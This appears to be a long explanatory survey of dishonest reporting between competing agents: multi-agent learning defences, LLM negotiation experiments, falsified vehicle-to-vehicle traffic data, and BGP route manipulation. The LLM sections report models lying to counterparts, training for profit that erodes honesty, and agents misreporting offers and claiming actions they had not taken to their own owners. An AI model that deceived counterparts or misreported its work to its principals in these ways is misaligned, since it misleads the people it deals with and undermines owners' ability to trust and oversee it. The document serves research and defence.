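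In a new version of the coverage task, the self-interested agent covered 430% as much ground as an average teammate without the filter and 82% as much with it. The group reached 64% of a fully cooperative team's early coverage without the filter and 92% with it. When every agent was honest, the filter made almost no difference.

The filter was much weaker against an agent trained to get past it. That agent covered 269% as much ground as a teammate when there was no filter, and 238% when there was one. The group still reached 80% of the cooperative team's early coverage, compared with 64% against the other lying agent with no filter. To avoid detection, the agent had to keep its messages close to honest ones, which limited the damage.

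Mitchell and colleagues explain why no filter can eliminate this problem. A filter that lets honest messages through must also let through any message that looks enough like them, and a capable liar can make its messages similar enough. They suggest making lying harder by having receivers remember what each sender said earlier and check whether the sender's movements fit its claims.

The number of liars a filter allows for also matters. In a separate task, eight agents, three of them liars, had to classify a scene from partial views. The honest agents reached 52% accuracy with a filter that allowed for only one liar and 71% with one that allowed for three.

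### Acting on the majority

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee that holds whatever the false messages contain. The agent forms many small groups from the messages it receives, works out an action from each group alone, and takes the median of those actions. If the possible actions are separate options instead of quantities, it takes a majority vote.

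Suppose a drone receives nine messages, calculates a speed from each of the 36 possible pairs, and chooses the median. If two messages are false, 21 pairs contain only honest messages. The other 15 pairs could give any speed, but they are too few to move the median outside the range of speeds from the honest pairs. If three messages are false, only 15 honest pairs remain, and the median could fall outside that range.

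The drone could instead consider the messages one at a time. The median would then stay within the honest range even if up to four of the nine messages were false. But each suggestion would rest on a single message, so the drone could no longer combine what two others have seen.

In simulations with nine or ten agents that used pairs, one or two false senders barely reduced the protected agent's reward. Unprotected agents sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages.

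Sun and colleagues assume that fewer than half the messages are false, because an attacker would need considerable resources to take over more channels without detection. But a company that owns five of the nine cars around a junction legitimately controls a majority of the messages without breaking into any car, so its false report would outvote the four true ones. Giving each company one vote would help, provided the receiver knew who owned each car and the companies did not all gain from the same lie.

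Both methods also require messages to describe something that several agents can observe. Other cars can contradict a false report of a blocked lane, but they cannot check a claim about whether a passenger is late or where a rival's car plans to turn after the next junction.

Later research has mostly refined ways to defend a single team. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) trains an adversary to find and block the channels a team depends on most, then retrains the team to manage without them. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) notes that methods for detecting malicious messages typically add communication stages, which increase the resources needed for training and deployment. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (November 2026) still describes the danger as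 an outsider who intercepts messages or hijacks a teammate. It is harder for an operator to exclude a competitor that is entitled to use the road than a hijacked teammate it has detected.

### Language models that bargain for different owners

Language models can mislead a counterpart without millions of practice rounds, because they have learned from human text how people bargain. The agents that made decisions for Manhattan drivers had little opportunity to mislead, since they mainly accepted or refused offers. Researchers have since studied models that negotiate with each other in words.

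Misleading statements are common in these experiments. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that bid against each other had a deception rate above 84% even when their instructions did not mention deception. For *PieArena* (2026), Zhu, Cui and colleagues collected more than 25,000 negotiations based on business-school exercises. As measured by a judging model, the lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but at most slightly above 10% for xAI's models. The two papers used different tasks and definitions of dishonesty, so their rates are not directly comparable.

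Lying does not seem to have helped the models much. In *Evolving Deception*, GPT-5's bids had a higher density of false claims when it was explicitly allowed to deceive, but it did not win more often. In *PieArena*, xAI's Grok-4 told comparatively few lies and still ranked third in price negotiations when it had tools for tracking them and planning its next step.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, looked more closely at why. In their experiment, a buyer and a seller each have a private limit, the highest price the buyer will pay or the lowest the seller will accept. In each of up to six rounds, both name a price and send a message. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The buyer's limit is always above the seller's, so a deal always benefits the pair. Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself over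 cheap goods such as rice and soap.

In some runs, one agent knew both limits and the other knew only a range for its counterpart's limit. A judging model rated the informed agents' honesty on a scale from 0 (an outright lie) to 4 (full openness). All five models scored between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the level for statements that are misleading but technically true. One seller whose limit was $1.29, for example, called $1.95 a "fair price". The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, scoring 2.3 to 2.7 on a scale where 2 means weighing claims critically.

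Agents that did not know their counterpart's limit got the better deal. Uninformed buyers took 58–70% of the gain from trade, and uninformed sellers took 62–68%. In about two thirds of the runs, the uninformed agent unknowingly opened with a price beyond its counterpart's true limit, which left it room to concede. Informed agents knew that a deal was possible and conceded more easily. Private knowledge would normally be an advantage in bargaining, but these models did not use it well.

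### Training for profit

It is little reassurance that agents lie unskillfully, because companies will train them to earn more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in this way, rewarding it only for its share of the gain from trade. As with the newcomer on the grid, the reward included no term for honesty.

Training only the seller raised the price by 35–47% of the gain from trade, depending on the training method, and reduced the seller's honesty by up to 0.72 points. With one method, the average price exceeded the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer bought at a loss. Training only the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the gain and reduced the buyer's honesty by 0.35 points.

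The researchers then blocked the messages, so the agents could see only each other's prices. The trained buyer's advantage almost disappeared, which suggests it depended on what the buyer wrote. The trained seller still pushed the price up, but it closed only 2.5% of deals, compared with 63% when it could send messages.

When the same model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, the sellers became more aggressive and less honest, and more negotiations ended without a deal. Buyer and seller together lost up to 14% of the available gain. The result resembles that of the packet game, but the loss was uneven because sellers gained in some conditions while buyers lost more.

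These results come from one small model with its reasoning switched off, so larger models may respond differently to this training. The honesty scores also depend on the judge. A second judging model ranked the experiments in almost the same order but classified more statements as outright lies.

### When the owner is in the room

An agent does not necessarily become more honest when its owner supervises it. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In some, the agent bargained alone using its owner's written preferences, while in others it could consult a simulated owner, who had to approve the deal.

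With an owner present, agents obtained 13.7% more on average, but their rate of misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled. Some agents threatened to turn to buyers who did not exist, while others misstated how much the other side had conceded. The misconduct category also includes confused accounts of the negotiation and offers of terms the agent had no power to grant, so not all of it was deliberate deception.

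Pan and colleagues attribute the better deals to the information that owners supplied, not to the misconduct. When the owner answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", the financial gain disappeared but the misconduct continued. The researchers also found no correlation between misconduct and payoffs.

Agents also misled their own side. In 14.3% of games with an owner present, the agent misreported an offer, falsely claimed to have done something, or pressed the owner to hurry without a reason. One agent told its owner that the counterpart had offered $52 when the offer was $48. The assumption made so far, that models act in their operator's interest, therefore does not always hold. A company needs honest reports from its own agents before it can report honestly to its rivals.

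### Strong agents against weak ones

When two companies use different models, the company with the stronger model may gain more from its negotiating skill than from lies. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, paired models of unequal strength to negotiate the prices of electronics, vehicles and houses. Sellers with a weak model received prices about 9.5% lower on average than when two strong models faced each other, and 14% lower in the worst pairing. Buyers with a weak model paid about 2% more.

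Some buyer agents lost money by being truthful about their budgets. Sellers asked buyers early in the conversation how much they could spend, and many answered despite instructions not to reveal their budget unless necessary. The sellers then aimed for that figure, and some buyers paid more than the listed retail price.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested models of unequal strength that traded for real owners. In December 2025, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in an office marketplace, with no human involvement once the bargaining started. The company ran the market four times in parallel. The employees exchanged goods based on one run, in which everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

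For the same item, Opus charged $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference.

The owners hardly noticed the difference between the models' deals, rating those by Opus an average of 4.05 and those by Haiku 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The team on the grid recovered from its dishonest newcomer because training measured every square it lost. Owners who see only their own deal, and think it fair, have no such signal that their agent needs replacing.

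## False reports between connected vehicles

A connected car reports mostly numbers, such as its position and speed, and other machines act on them within seconds. A company that falsified these numbers might get its cars a longer green light or a clearer road.

### What vehicles report and who acts on it

A car with vehicle-to-everything (V2X) equipment broadcasts a safety message about ten times a second. Some traffic signals use these messages to decide which lanes get a green light. Cars may also request priority at a junction or share what their sensors detect. Navigation services such as Google's Waze collect positions and speeds from phones and hazard reports from drivers, and use them to route other drivers around jams.

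| Report | Who acts on it | Possible gain from exaggerating or inventing | Possible gain from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and speed | Traffic signals, nearby cars | More green time for the company's lane | Rivals cannot see where the fleet waits |
| Hazard | Nearby cars, navigation services | Rivals slow down or turn off | Rivals lose time at an obstacle the fleet avoids |
| Congestion | Navigation services | Other drivers leave a road the fleet uses | Rivals drive into a jam |
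| Request to cross a junction | Junction controller | An earlier crossing | A slot the car no longer needs stays closed to rivals |
| Sensor data | Nearby cars | A rival's car brakes or gives way | A rival's car cannot see past a parked lorry |

The gain depends on how many of the company's vehicles are nearby. Suppose 100 cars use a street and a company falsely reports a jam there. Its own cars ignore the report, but half of the other drivers leave, and each departure saves every remaining car two seconds. A company with k cars on the street then gains

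k × (100 − k)/2 × 2 = k(100 − k) seconds.

With the same report, it gains 99 seconds with one car, 15 minutes with ten, and about 42 minutes with fifty, while the diverted drivers lose time. The gain shrinks once its cars make up more than half of the traffic, because fewer drivers are left to divert.

### False jams on navigation services

In 2014, some Los Angeles residents said they would report fake crashes and jams to keep Waze users off their streets. Months later the traffic was still there, according to TheBlaze (2014). A Waze spokesperson quoted in Geoawesomeness' *Local community in LA use Waze to report fake traffic jams* said that the next 50 people to drive down the street with the app running would cancel out such reports.

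A resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, used the same tactic when a nearby street repair sent drivers past his house (Brasuell, 2016, *Waze vs. Residential Neighborhoods*). Every rush hour, he reported a wreck, a speed trap or another blockage on his street. According to the Daily Herald, he kept this up for two weeks before Waze removed him.

The Guardian's *Berlin artist uses 99 phones to trick Google into traffic jam alert* (2020) describes how the artist Simon Weckert made Google Maps show a jam by pulling a cart of 99 phones through Berlin at walking pace. The phones really were there and moving slowly, but Google wrongly inferred that they were in 99 slow cars. According to Android Authority, the map returned to normal if a vehicle drove past the cart at ordinary speed.

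Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues produced the same effect on a larger scale in *Exploiting Social Navigation*, using many fake drivers to create false jams on Waze and change other users' routes.

Residents, an artist and researchers faked these jams. None of these accounts records a fleet operator deliberately sending false reports, and neither do the studies of signals, junctions and shared sensors described below, which measure what a dishonest sender could achieve. A fleet would find it easier to sustain a false jam than the residents of Los Angeles did, because ordinary drivers correct a false jam by driving through it, and on a quiet street most of the passing cars might belong to the company that reported it.

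### One false car at a traffic signal

The US Department of Transportation sponsored I-SIG, a signal system that uses cars' safety messages to plan its green lights. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, it cut total delay by 26.6%. In 2018, Chen, Yin and colleagues simulated the system with one vehicle sending a false position and speed, and total delay rose by up to 68.1% (*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*). If delay with the old signals is 100, I-SIG lowers it to 73.4 when messages are honest but raises it to as much as 123.4 when one vehicle sends false ones.

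Chen and colleagues also simulated a real junction, using traffic they had filmed and counted there. Queues of left-turning cars spilled out of their lanes and blocked whole approaches. While the jam lasted, 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

One vehicle among a hundred or more could do this because the roadside computer had too little power to plan far ahead, which gave a single late arrival great influence over the plan. A more powerful computer would help, but the system has a second weakness. Until about 95% of cars carry the equipment, it estimates where the unequipped cars are from the equipped cars' messages, so one false message can distort the estimates for many cars.

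A sender of false reports does not need to know in advance how the traffic signal is controlled. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, simulated a sender that could learn the control rule only by watching the traffic and the lights. Total delay rose by 19% when it reported one fake vehicle at a time and by 23% when it could report up to ten.

The senders in both studies wanted to cause congestion, which would also slow a company's own cars at the junction. *Falsified Data Attack on Backpressure-based Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Yen, Ghosal and Zhang, 2018) simulates drivers who are more like a self-interested operator. One of the signals it tests gives priority to lanes where the first car has waited longest, and the dishonest drivers claimed to have arrived 500 seconds earlier than they did. Five of them in quiet lanes raised the number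 of five-second green periods for their direction from 1,005 to 1,152 over ten hours, a gain of about 12 minutes at the expense of other traffic. The gain was 111 periods when the dishonest drivers were in busy lanes.

When a false report gains a lane extra green time, every car in that lane benefits, so a company with six cars in the queue gets six times as many of its cars through sooner as a lone driver who sends the same message. A signal that used only the length of each queue was unaffected by false arrival times, though it would presumably respond to reports of cars that don't exist.

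### Reserving a time to cross

Automated cars could also book their crossings individually. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes a system in which an approaching car sends the junction's computer its expected arrival time, speed and size. The computer divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them. If every tile on the path is free when the car would cross it, the computer confirms the booking and holds the tiles. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car, which may not enter without a booking, slows down and sends another request.

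Under the basic rule described in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), if two cars request the same tiles of an intersection for the same time, the first to ask gets them. This rewards early requests, even those made before a car's arrival time is known. In this version of the system, each car can hold only one booking, because a new request cancels the old one. But a company with ten cars approaching can hold ten bookings, and it could use one car's booking to keep a slot from rivals until another of its cars is ready.

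Dresner and Stone ran into a similar problem with honest cars. Cars at the back of a queue expected to speed up and booked tiles that the front car needed. This blocked the front car, so the cars behind it had to cancel their bookings, and the cycle could repeat many times. To prevent this, the computer estimates how far away each car is by multiplying its arrival speed by the time left. A car due in 6 seconds at 15 metres per second is about 90 metres away. Once the computer has rejected a car's request, it refuses cars further back in the same lane until a nearer one has a booking. A rejected car must also wait up to half a second before sending another request, which limits floods of requests.

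The distance estimate depends on the accuracy of the reported times and speeds, which Dresner and Stone thought cars had "no incentive to misrepresent". *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) shows that cars can have such an incentive. In its model, two cars report when they want to cross. The car that reports the earlier time goes first, at that time, and each car is worse off if it crosses earlier or later than it wants.

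Suppose each car needs the junction for 4 seconds. Car A's preferred crossing time is second 10, and it cannot arrive before 9.5. Car B's preferred time is second 11, but it could arrive at 8. If both report truthfully, A crosses at 10 and B at 14, three seconds late. If B instead reports 9.4 as its preferred time, it crosses then, only 1.6 seconds early, because A cannot arrive in time to go first. A has to wait until 13.4, 3.4 seconds late. B is better off, but the two cars' combined deviation from their true preferred times rises from 3 seconds to 5.

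The junction could require cars to cross exactly at the times they report. This discourages B from claiming a time it cannot keep, but B can keep 9.4, so the rule doesn't protect A. But early reports are not always harmful. If both cars want second 10 and can arrive well before it, they undercut each other until both report 8. One then crosses at 8 and the other at 12, so each is two seconds from its preferred time, instead of one being on time and the other four seconds late. Sayin and colleagues also present a strategyproof mechanism that submits times on the cars' behalf, but it covers only two cars.

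Cars may also lie to get priority. Dresner and Stone let ambulances flag their requests as emergencies, and they note that ordinary cars might use the flag too unless it requires something like a secret key. *Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes small junctions with no computer, where cars broadcast their claims to each other. A stopped car has priority over a moving one, so a moving car can gain by claiming to have stopped. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues see little reason for cars to lie about their lane or exit time, because the liar might be hit. They suggest random checks, with penalties for cars that falsely claim to have stopped.

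### Borrowing another car's eyes

In shared perception, cars exchange what their sensors detect so that each can see around obstacles. They can send raw measurements from lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), partly processed data, or a finished list of objects. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested what one dishonest car could make another car see.

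With raw or partly processed data, the dishonest car succeeded in at least 86% of simulated attempts, whether adding an object or hiding a real one. The researchers also used scenes recorded with real cars at a test site. In one, Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped for a vehicle that did not exist. In another, it pulled out in front of a vehicle that the false data had hidden, and reported a collision.

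By contrast, when cars shared object lists, a false sender could add an object 98.7% of the time but could make one disappear only 0.3% of the time, because leaving an object off one list has no effect if another car includes it. To hide an object in raw data, the sender must make up measurements of the place where it stands.

In Zhang and colleagues' defence, each car shares a map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. A reported vehicle is suspicious if another car's map marks its location as free, and so is an occupied patch of road where nobody has reported a vehicle. In simulation, the defence caught 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%. For pedestrians, who take up less space on the map, the false-alarm rate rose to about 14%.

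When the researchers also counted ordinary perception errors, the defence found over 80% of problems in the tests with invented objects but only about 40% in those with hidden ones. They attribute the low figure mainly to honest errors beyond the range of the maps. The maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the car.

The defence works only if at least one honest car sees the disputed spot. A second dishonest car lowered the detection rate by 5% on average. Like majority voting, the defence can therefore fail where one company owns most of the cars, for example near a robotaxi depot.

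More recent false data are also harder to detect. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) presents an attack that evades anomaly checks while altering the positions of objects at moments chosen to provoke unsafe driving. The paper also proposes a defence that checks individual objects and is better at detecting such small changes.

### What a signature proves

The US Department of Transportation's plan for connected vehicles gives cars digital certificates and requires them to sign every safety message with one. The receiver can check that a certified device sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. This keeps out uncertified senders and stops one car from posing as another.

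Suppose a certified car is 80 metres from a junction but reports that it is 20 metres away. The signature check succeeds because it only confirms that the car signed the report. Huang and colleagues state that the certificate system cannot detect such messages, and Chen and colleagues assumed in their simulations that the certificate system worked perfectly. The signature is still useful if the lie is later proven, because it links the message to the device that sent it.

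Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, propose detecting false reports by checking cars' messages against roadside sensors, which a fleet operator doesn't control. Such checks can reject honest messages or let false ones through. *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks for traffic signal control* (2017) simulated several filters against reports of nonexistent cars at a traffic signal. With one combination of real and false traffic, one filter caused more delay than having no filter.

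A withheld report is harder to detect than an invented one because there is no statement to check against other evidence. An honest car may also fail to report a hazard because its sensor was dirty, its view was blocked or its message got lost. Suppose one message in ten gets lost, and a car passes twenty hazards that other cars have confirmed. An honest car will seem to miss two on average, and four or more about 13% of the time. A car that deliberately withholds two reports will seem to miss about four, which is too few to prove that it withheld any.

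The difference becomes visible over a whole fleet. If a company's cars pass 2,000 confirmed hazards, about 200 reports should be missing if the company reports honestly, and about 380 if it withholds a tenth of its reports. But an investigator would have to show that the cars' sensors had detected the hazards. In heavy traffic, other cars will usually report the hazard anyway, so withholding a report works best on empty roads, where the company's car is the only one present.

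The last defence is to exclude the sender, as Waze did when it removed the man in Takoma Park. An authority can exclude a car by withdrawing its certificates, so that other vehicles ignore its messages. To gather enough evidence, the authority must link the car's messages over weeks, but this is difficult because cars change identifiers to stop rivals from tracking a fleet. The authority could keep a confidential record of which identifiers belong to which company, but the company would have to trust it with that record.

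Exclusion also works poorly against a large company. Losing one car's certificates hardly matters to an operator with 4,000 cars. Excluding all 4,000 would hurt the company, but every other car in the city would then have to ignore the fleet's collision warnings, nearly all of which may be true.

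## Competing network routers and the routes they announce

Unlike a car, which can use its cameras to detect a false report about the street ahead, a network cannot directly observe the links beyond its neighbours. It relies on other networks' announcements to route traffic to distant addresses. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which carries these announcements, has no built-in way to check them.

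### How a route spreads

Suppose network D holds a block of internet addresses. D announces the block to its neighbours, including B. B can now reach D, and announces the route B–D to its own neighbours. If one of them, A, starts to use this route, it puts its own name at the front and announces A–B–D. Announcements spread outwards from D, and packets travel towards it.

Each network keeps repeating three steps:

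1. It collects its neighbours' latest routes to D and discards any that already include itself, since packets on such a route would go round in a circle.
2. It picks the route it prefers and sends its traffic for D to the neighbour that announced it.
3. It announces the chosen route to some or all of its neighbours.

A router usually compares routes first by a preference its operator has set, then by the number of networks on the route, and then by a series of tie-breakers. Operators don't need a map of the internet and don't have to explain their preferences.

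### Customers, providers and peers

Preferences depend heavily on transit and peering contracts. In a transit contract, the network that pays is the customer and the one that carries its traffic is the provider. Levin, Schapira and Zohar (2007), in *The Strategic Justification for BGP*, set out three rules that Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford derived from these contracts:

- No network is indirectly its own provider. If A buys from B and B buys from C, C does not buy from A.
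- An operator prefers routes through customers, who pay it, to routes through peers, which are free, and prefers both to routes through providers, whom it has to pay.
- An operator carries traffic between two neighbours only if at least one of them is its customer.

The third rule limits which routes a network announces. A regional network with two providers does not announce routes it learned from one provider to the other. If it did, it might carry traffic between the two providers and pay both of them for it. Engineers call an announcement that breaks this rule a route leak. It can be a configuration error or a deliberate attempt to draw traffic.

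### A route that does not exist

Levin, Schapira and Zohar (2008), in *Interdomain Routing and Games*, model BGP as a game between networks that all want to reach the same destination. Each network privately assigns a value to every possible route. The game has infinitely many rounds, and messages may arrive late. If a network's route eventually stops changing, its payoff is the value of that route. Otherwise it gets nothing.

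One of their examples has three networks, A, B and M, with a cable between each pair. A and B each have a cable to D, but M does not. Any routes missing from the table rank below the listed ones.

| Network | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | A–B–D | A–D |
| B | B–M–D | B–D |
| M | M–A–D | M–A–B–D |

B prefers to reach D through M, but the route B–M–D does not exist. If everyone is honest, B therefore uses its own cable to D. A then gets its first choice by going through B, while M gets only its second choice, M–A–B–D.

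M can do better by falsely telling B that it has a direct link to D. B switches to the apparent route B–M–D and announces the change. A's route through B would now be A–B–M–D, which A ranks below its own cable, so A switches to A–D. M's packets then travel M–A–D, M's first choice. B's packets actually travel B–M–A–D, a worse route for B than the cable it stopped using.

To plan this lie, M has to know how A and B rank their routes. It also has to keep B from tracing where B's packets go. Levin and colleagues (2007) suggest that these difficulties help explain why BGP has held up in practice.

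### When following BGP pays

Routing in the example settles whether or not M lies, but with some preferences routing never settles. Suppose A, B and C each have a cable to D, but A would rather go through B, B through C, and C through A, as long as that neighbour uses its own cable to D. If A goes through B, C can no longer get C–A–D and uses its own cable. B then switches to C. This turns A's route into A–B–C–D, so A goes back to its own cable. C can then switch to A, and the changes continue for ever.

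A dispute wheel is a circle of networks in which each would rather route through the next one than use a route that avoids it. If there is no dispute wheel, BGP always settles on a single stable outcome. Networks that follow the three contract rules cannot form a dispute wheel.

The example with M contains no dispute wheel, so the absence of one is not enough to make honesty M's best strategy. B also needs route verification, a way to check that a route M announces is really available to M. Levin and colleagues prove that BGP is incentive-compatible when both conditions hold. M can still hide routes, misstate its preferences or tell its neighbours different things, but none of this gets it a better route. Most earlier designs required payments between networks, but this result does not.

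The proof supposes that M gains from some deviation and derives a contradiction. M's better route was not available when everyone was honest, so some network X on that route must have chosen another route that it preferred. X would have kept its earlier route after M's deviation if it were still available, so some network Y on X's earlier route must have switched to a route that Y prefers. The same reasoning applies to Y and to each network that follows. Because the number of networks is finite, one eventually repeats, and the networks in between form a dispute wheel. Verification matters when the wheel includes M, because the argument then requires M's announced route to be real.

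A group of any size also cannot get one member a better route without leaving another with a worse one, provided that verification still works when many networks try to deceive the one that checks.

The guarantee assumes that everyone outside the group follows BGP, so the protocol is not strategyproof. A network that follows BGP while its neighbours do not could end up worse off. Simply dropping the limit on preferences would not work either. Levin and colleagues prove that if a protocol settles on an outcome for every possible set of preferences, has at least three possible outcomes and gives networks no reason to lie, it must always give one particular network its favourite route.

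Honest routing can still produce a poor result for the networks as a group. Suppose network T values its route to D through X at 2 and its route through Y at 1. Ten other networks can reach D only through T, and each values the route through X at 1 and the route through Y at 10. T chooses X, for a total value of 12, although Y would give a total of 101. Any outcome that is better for another network is worse for T, and in a model without payments the ten networks cannot compensate T for switching.

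A central planner would also struggle to maximize the operators' total value. Levin and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about which computing problems are hard, no efficient method can guarantee much more than 1/n of the greatest possible total in a network of n operators, even if they all follow the contract rules. A planner can guarantee 1/n simply by giving the operator with the most valuable route its choice.

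### Earning money from other networks' traffic

The discussion so far has assumed that an operator cares only about where its own packets go. In *Rationality and Traffic Attraction*, Goldberg, Halevi and colleagues (2008) also model the money a provider earns when customers send traffic through it. They find that this income restores the motive to lie, even with full route verification. Verification shows that a route is available to the network that announces it, but not that packets follow it.

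In one of their examples, a provider M can reach D directly or through another network, E. M's customer, C, also has its own cable to D. C prefers C–M–D, then C–D, then C–M–E–D. C may pay less per packet on its link to M and accept one intermediate network for the lower price, but not two. M prefers to go through E, perhaps because E is closer. Suppose M–E–D is worth 10 to M, M–D is worth 8, and C's traffic is worth 5.

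| M announces | M uses | C's packets travel | M's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| M–E–D | M–E–D | C–D | 10 |
| M–D | M–D | C–M–D | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| M–D | M–E–D | C–M–E–D | 10 + 5 = 15 |

M does best with the last option. The route M–D passes verification because D did announce its addresses to M. C gets its third choice while believing it has its first.

Goldberg and colleagues then looked for conditions that would restore the incentive to be honest. The table gives one sufficient set of conditions for each kind of income. Every set also requires that there be no dispute wheel.

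| What M earns from | Check needed | Conditions on the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but its own route | Route verification | None |
| The amount of traffic it attracts | Route verification | Neighbours agree on which of two routes is better. A network that announces a route to a neighbour also announces every route it ranks at least as high. |
| Customers' traffic on direct links | Loop check or route verification | As in the row above, plus the contract rules. Customers whose traffic is worth money judge routes from providers and peers only by which neighbour offers them. |
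| Traffic whose value depends on how it arrives | Loop check or route verification | Every network judges routes only by which neighbour offers them, and announces all its routes to a neighbour or none. |

The example fails the condition in the second row because M and C disagree about whether the direct route to D is better than the one through E.

The loop check is weaker than route verification and may be easier to introduce. A network reports any route it receives that lists it in a way it never announced, and the others punish the network that first announced the false route. This stops a network from using a false route to remove another network's preferred option. Suppose C can reach D through N or M, and prefers N. M falsely tells N that its own route is M–C–D. N prefers to route through M, so it adopts the route and announces it to C. C sees itself on the route, discards it to avoid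 a loop, and can then reach D only through M.

These conditions are demanding. An operator that follows the third contract rule usually cannot announce all its routes or none, because it must withhold some from its peers and providers. Every network has to comply, because one that doesn't can make it possible to lie to those that do. In the third row, one of M's best honest strategies is to announce nothing to peers and providers. If every network did that, the unpaid routes between peers would disappear.

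### Rewriting a label to win traffic

Operators already alter announcements in ways that attract traffic. Every BGP route carries an ORIGIN field, which records how the route first entered BGP. When two routes tie on preference and length, routers pick the one with the lower ORIGIN value. Under the standard, only the network where the route starts should set this field.

Cloudflare's *BGP ORIGIN attribute manipulation and its impact on the Internet* describes a test in which the company, which runs a large network, announced blocks of addresses with each of the three possible values of the ORIGIN field. Some network had reset the field to the most attractive value on about 70% of the paths Cloudflare observed for IPv4, the older internet address system, and 67% for the newer IPv6. Of the 606 networks whose behaviour Cloudflare could work out, only 64 rewrote the field this way, but these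 included 13 of the 50 highest-ranked networks in the world. Rewriting won them 18% more paths in IPv4 and 40% more in IPv6.

Cloudflare interprets this as competition for traffic and the income it brings. Some operators may only be defending themselves, because a network that leaves the field unchanged loses tie-breaks to one that rewrites it. The incentives are the same as in the packet game. The stakes are smaller than one might infer from the 70% figure, because the field matters only in a tie.

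Cloudflare suggests having every router set the field to the same value. The field would then no longer influence anyone's choice of route, so no one would gain by falsifying it.

### How far a false route reaches

In *How secure are secure interdomain routing protocols?*, Goldberg, Schapira and colleagues (2014) simulated larger lies on a November 2009 map of the internet. In one case, a medium-sized Canadian provider tried to attract traffic meant for an Austrian network. The table shows how many of the world's networks would have sent that traffic to the provider, depending on what the other networks checked.

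| What other networks check | What the provider announces | Networks attracted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It owns the addresses | 75% |
| Who owns the addresses | It has a direct link to the owner | 25% |
| Also that every link exists | A route over real links that nobody offered it | 10% |
| Also that each network on the route received it from the next | A real route, shorter than the one it uses | 1.7% |
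| (Honest behaviour) | The route it uses | 0.9% |

The lie in the fourth row is the one M told C. The provider announces a short route through its own provider, which it would have to pay, but sends the packets along a longer, cheaper route through a customer.

The researchers also picked manipulators and targets at random. With the strictest check in force everywhere, a manipulator still had a more than 10% chance of attracting at least a tenth of all networks, compared with about 0.01% for a network that behaved normally. It did this by announcing real routes to neighbours that should not have received them under the contract rules. About 85% of networks have no customers and so no reason to pass on anyone else's routes. When providers blocked these networks from doing so, the manipulator's chance fell to about 2%.

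The figures understate what is possible, because the manipulators in these simulations used a simple strategy and Goldberg and colleagues found cleverer ones that attract more. The figures also count networks instead of traffic and assume that all other operators follow the contract rules.

### Who pays for verification?

BGPsec, a standard for route verification, has each network sign the announcements it passes on. According to the engineer's blog Router Jockey, the protection ends at the first network on the route that doesn't support BGPsec. The first operator to pay for the upgrade therefore gets almost nothing from it. Secure routing is a public good, like the shared crash recordings, but it brings little benefit to anyone, including those that upgrade, until many networks have done so.

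Gill, Goldberg and Schapira (2011), in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, proposed using competition for traffic to spread secure routing. In their simulation, providers want only to carry more traffic to their customers. Networks that have secure routing prefer secure routes when the alternatives are otherwise equally good. If two providers offer equally long routes to the same customer and one adopts secure routing, it wins the traffic of secure networks that had been choosing between the two arbitrarily. The other then has to adopt secure routing to win that traffic back.

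In the simulation, a provider upgraded to secure routing if this would raise its traffic by more than 5%. It also gave customers that had no customers of their own a simpler version, which signs routes but leaves the checking to the provider. Starting from ten early adopters (five large carriers and five content companies such as Google and Facebook), secure routing spread to 85% of all networks and 65% of providers. When providers needed a larger traffic gain to justify upgrading, it took more early adopters to start the process. In some situations, a provider could also gain by switching secure routing off.

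Network engineers were not convinced. Randy Bush called the economic model naive in a post, and Goldberg (2011) answered him point by point in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*. Bush argued that prices have fallen so far that traffic between providers often costs more than it brings in, and that the few providers who play such games usually try to get rid of traffic. He also rejected the contract rules, saying that several of the largest carriers had preferred peers to customers for decades. He thought operators would adopt secure routing for the sake of security, and that the main obstacle was that it gave the registries that issue the certificates power over their routing.

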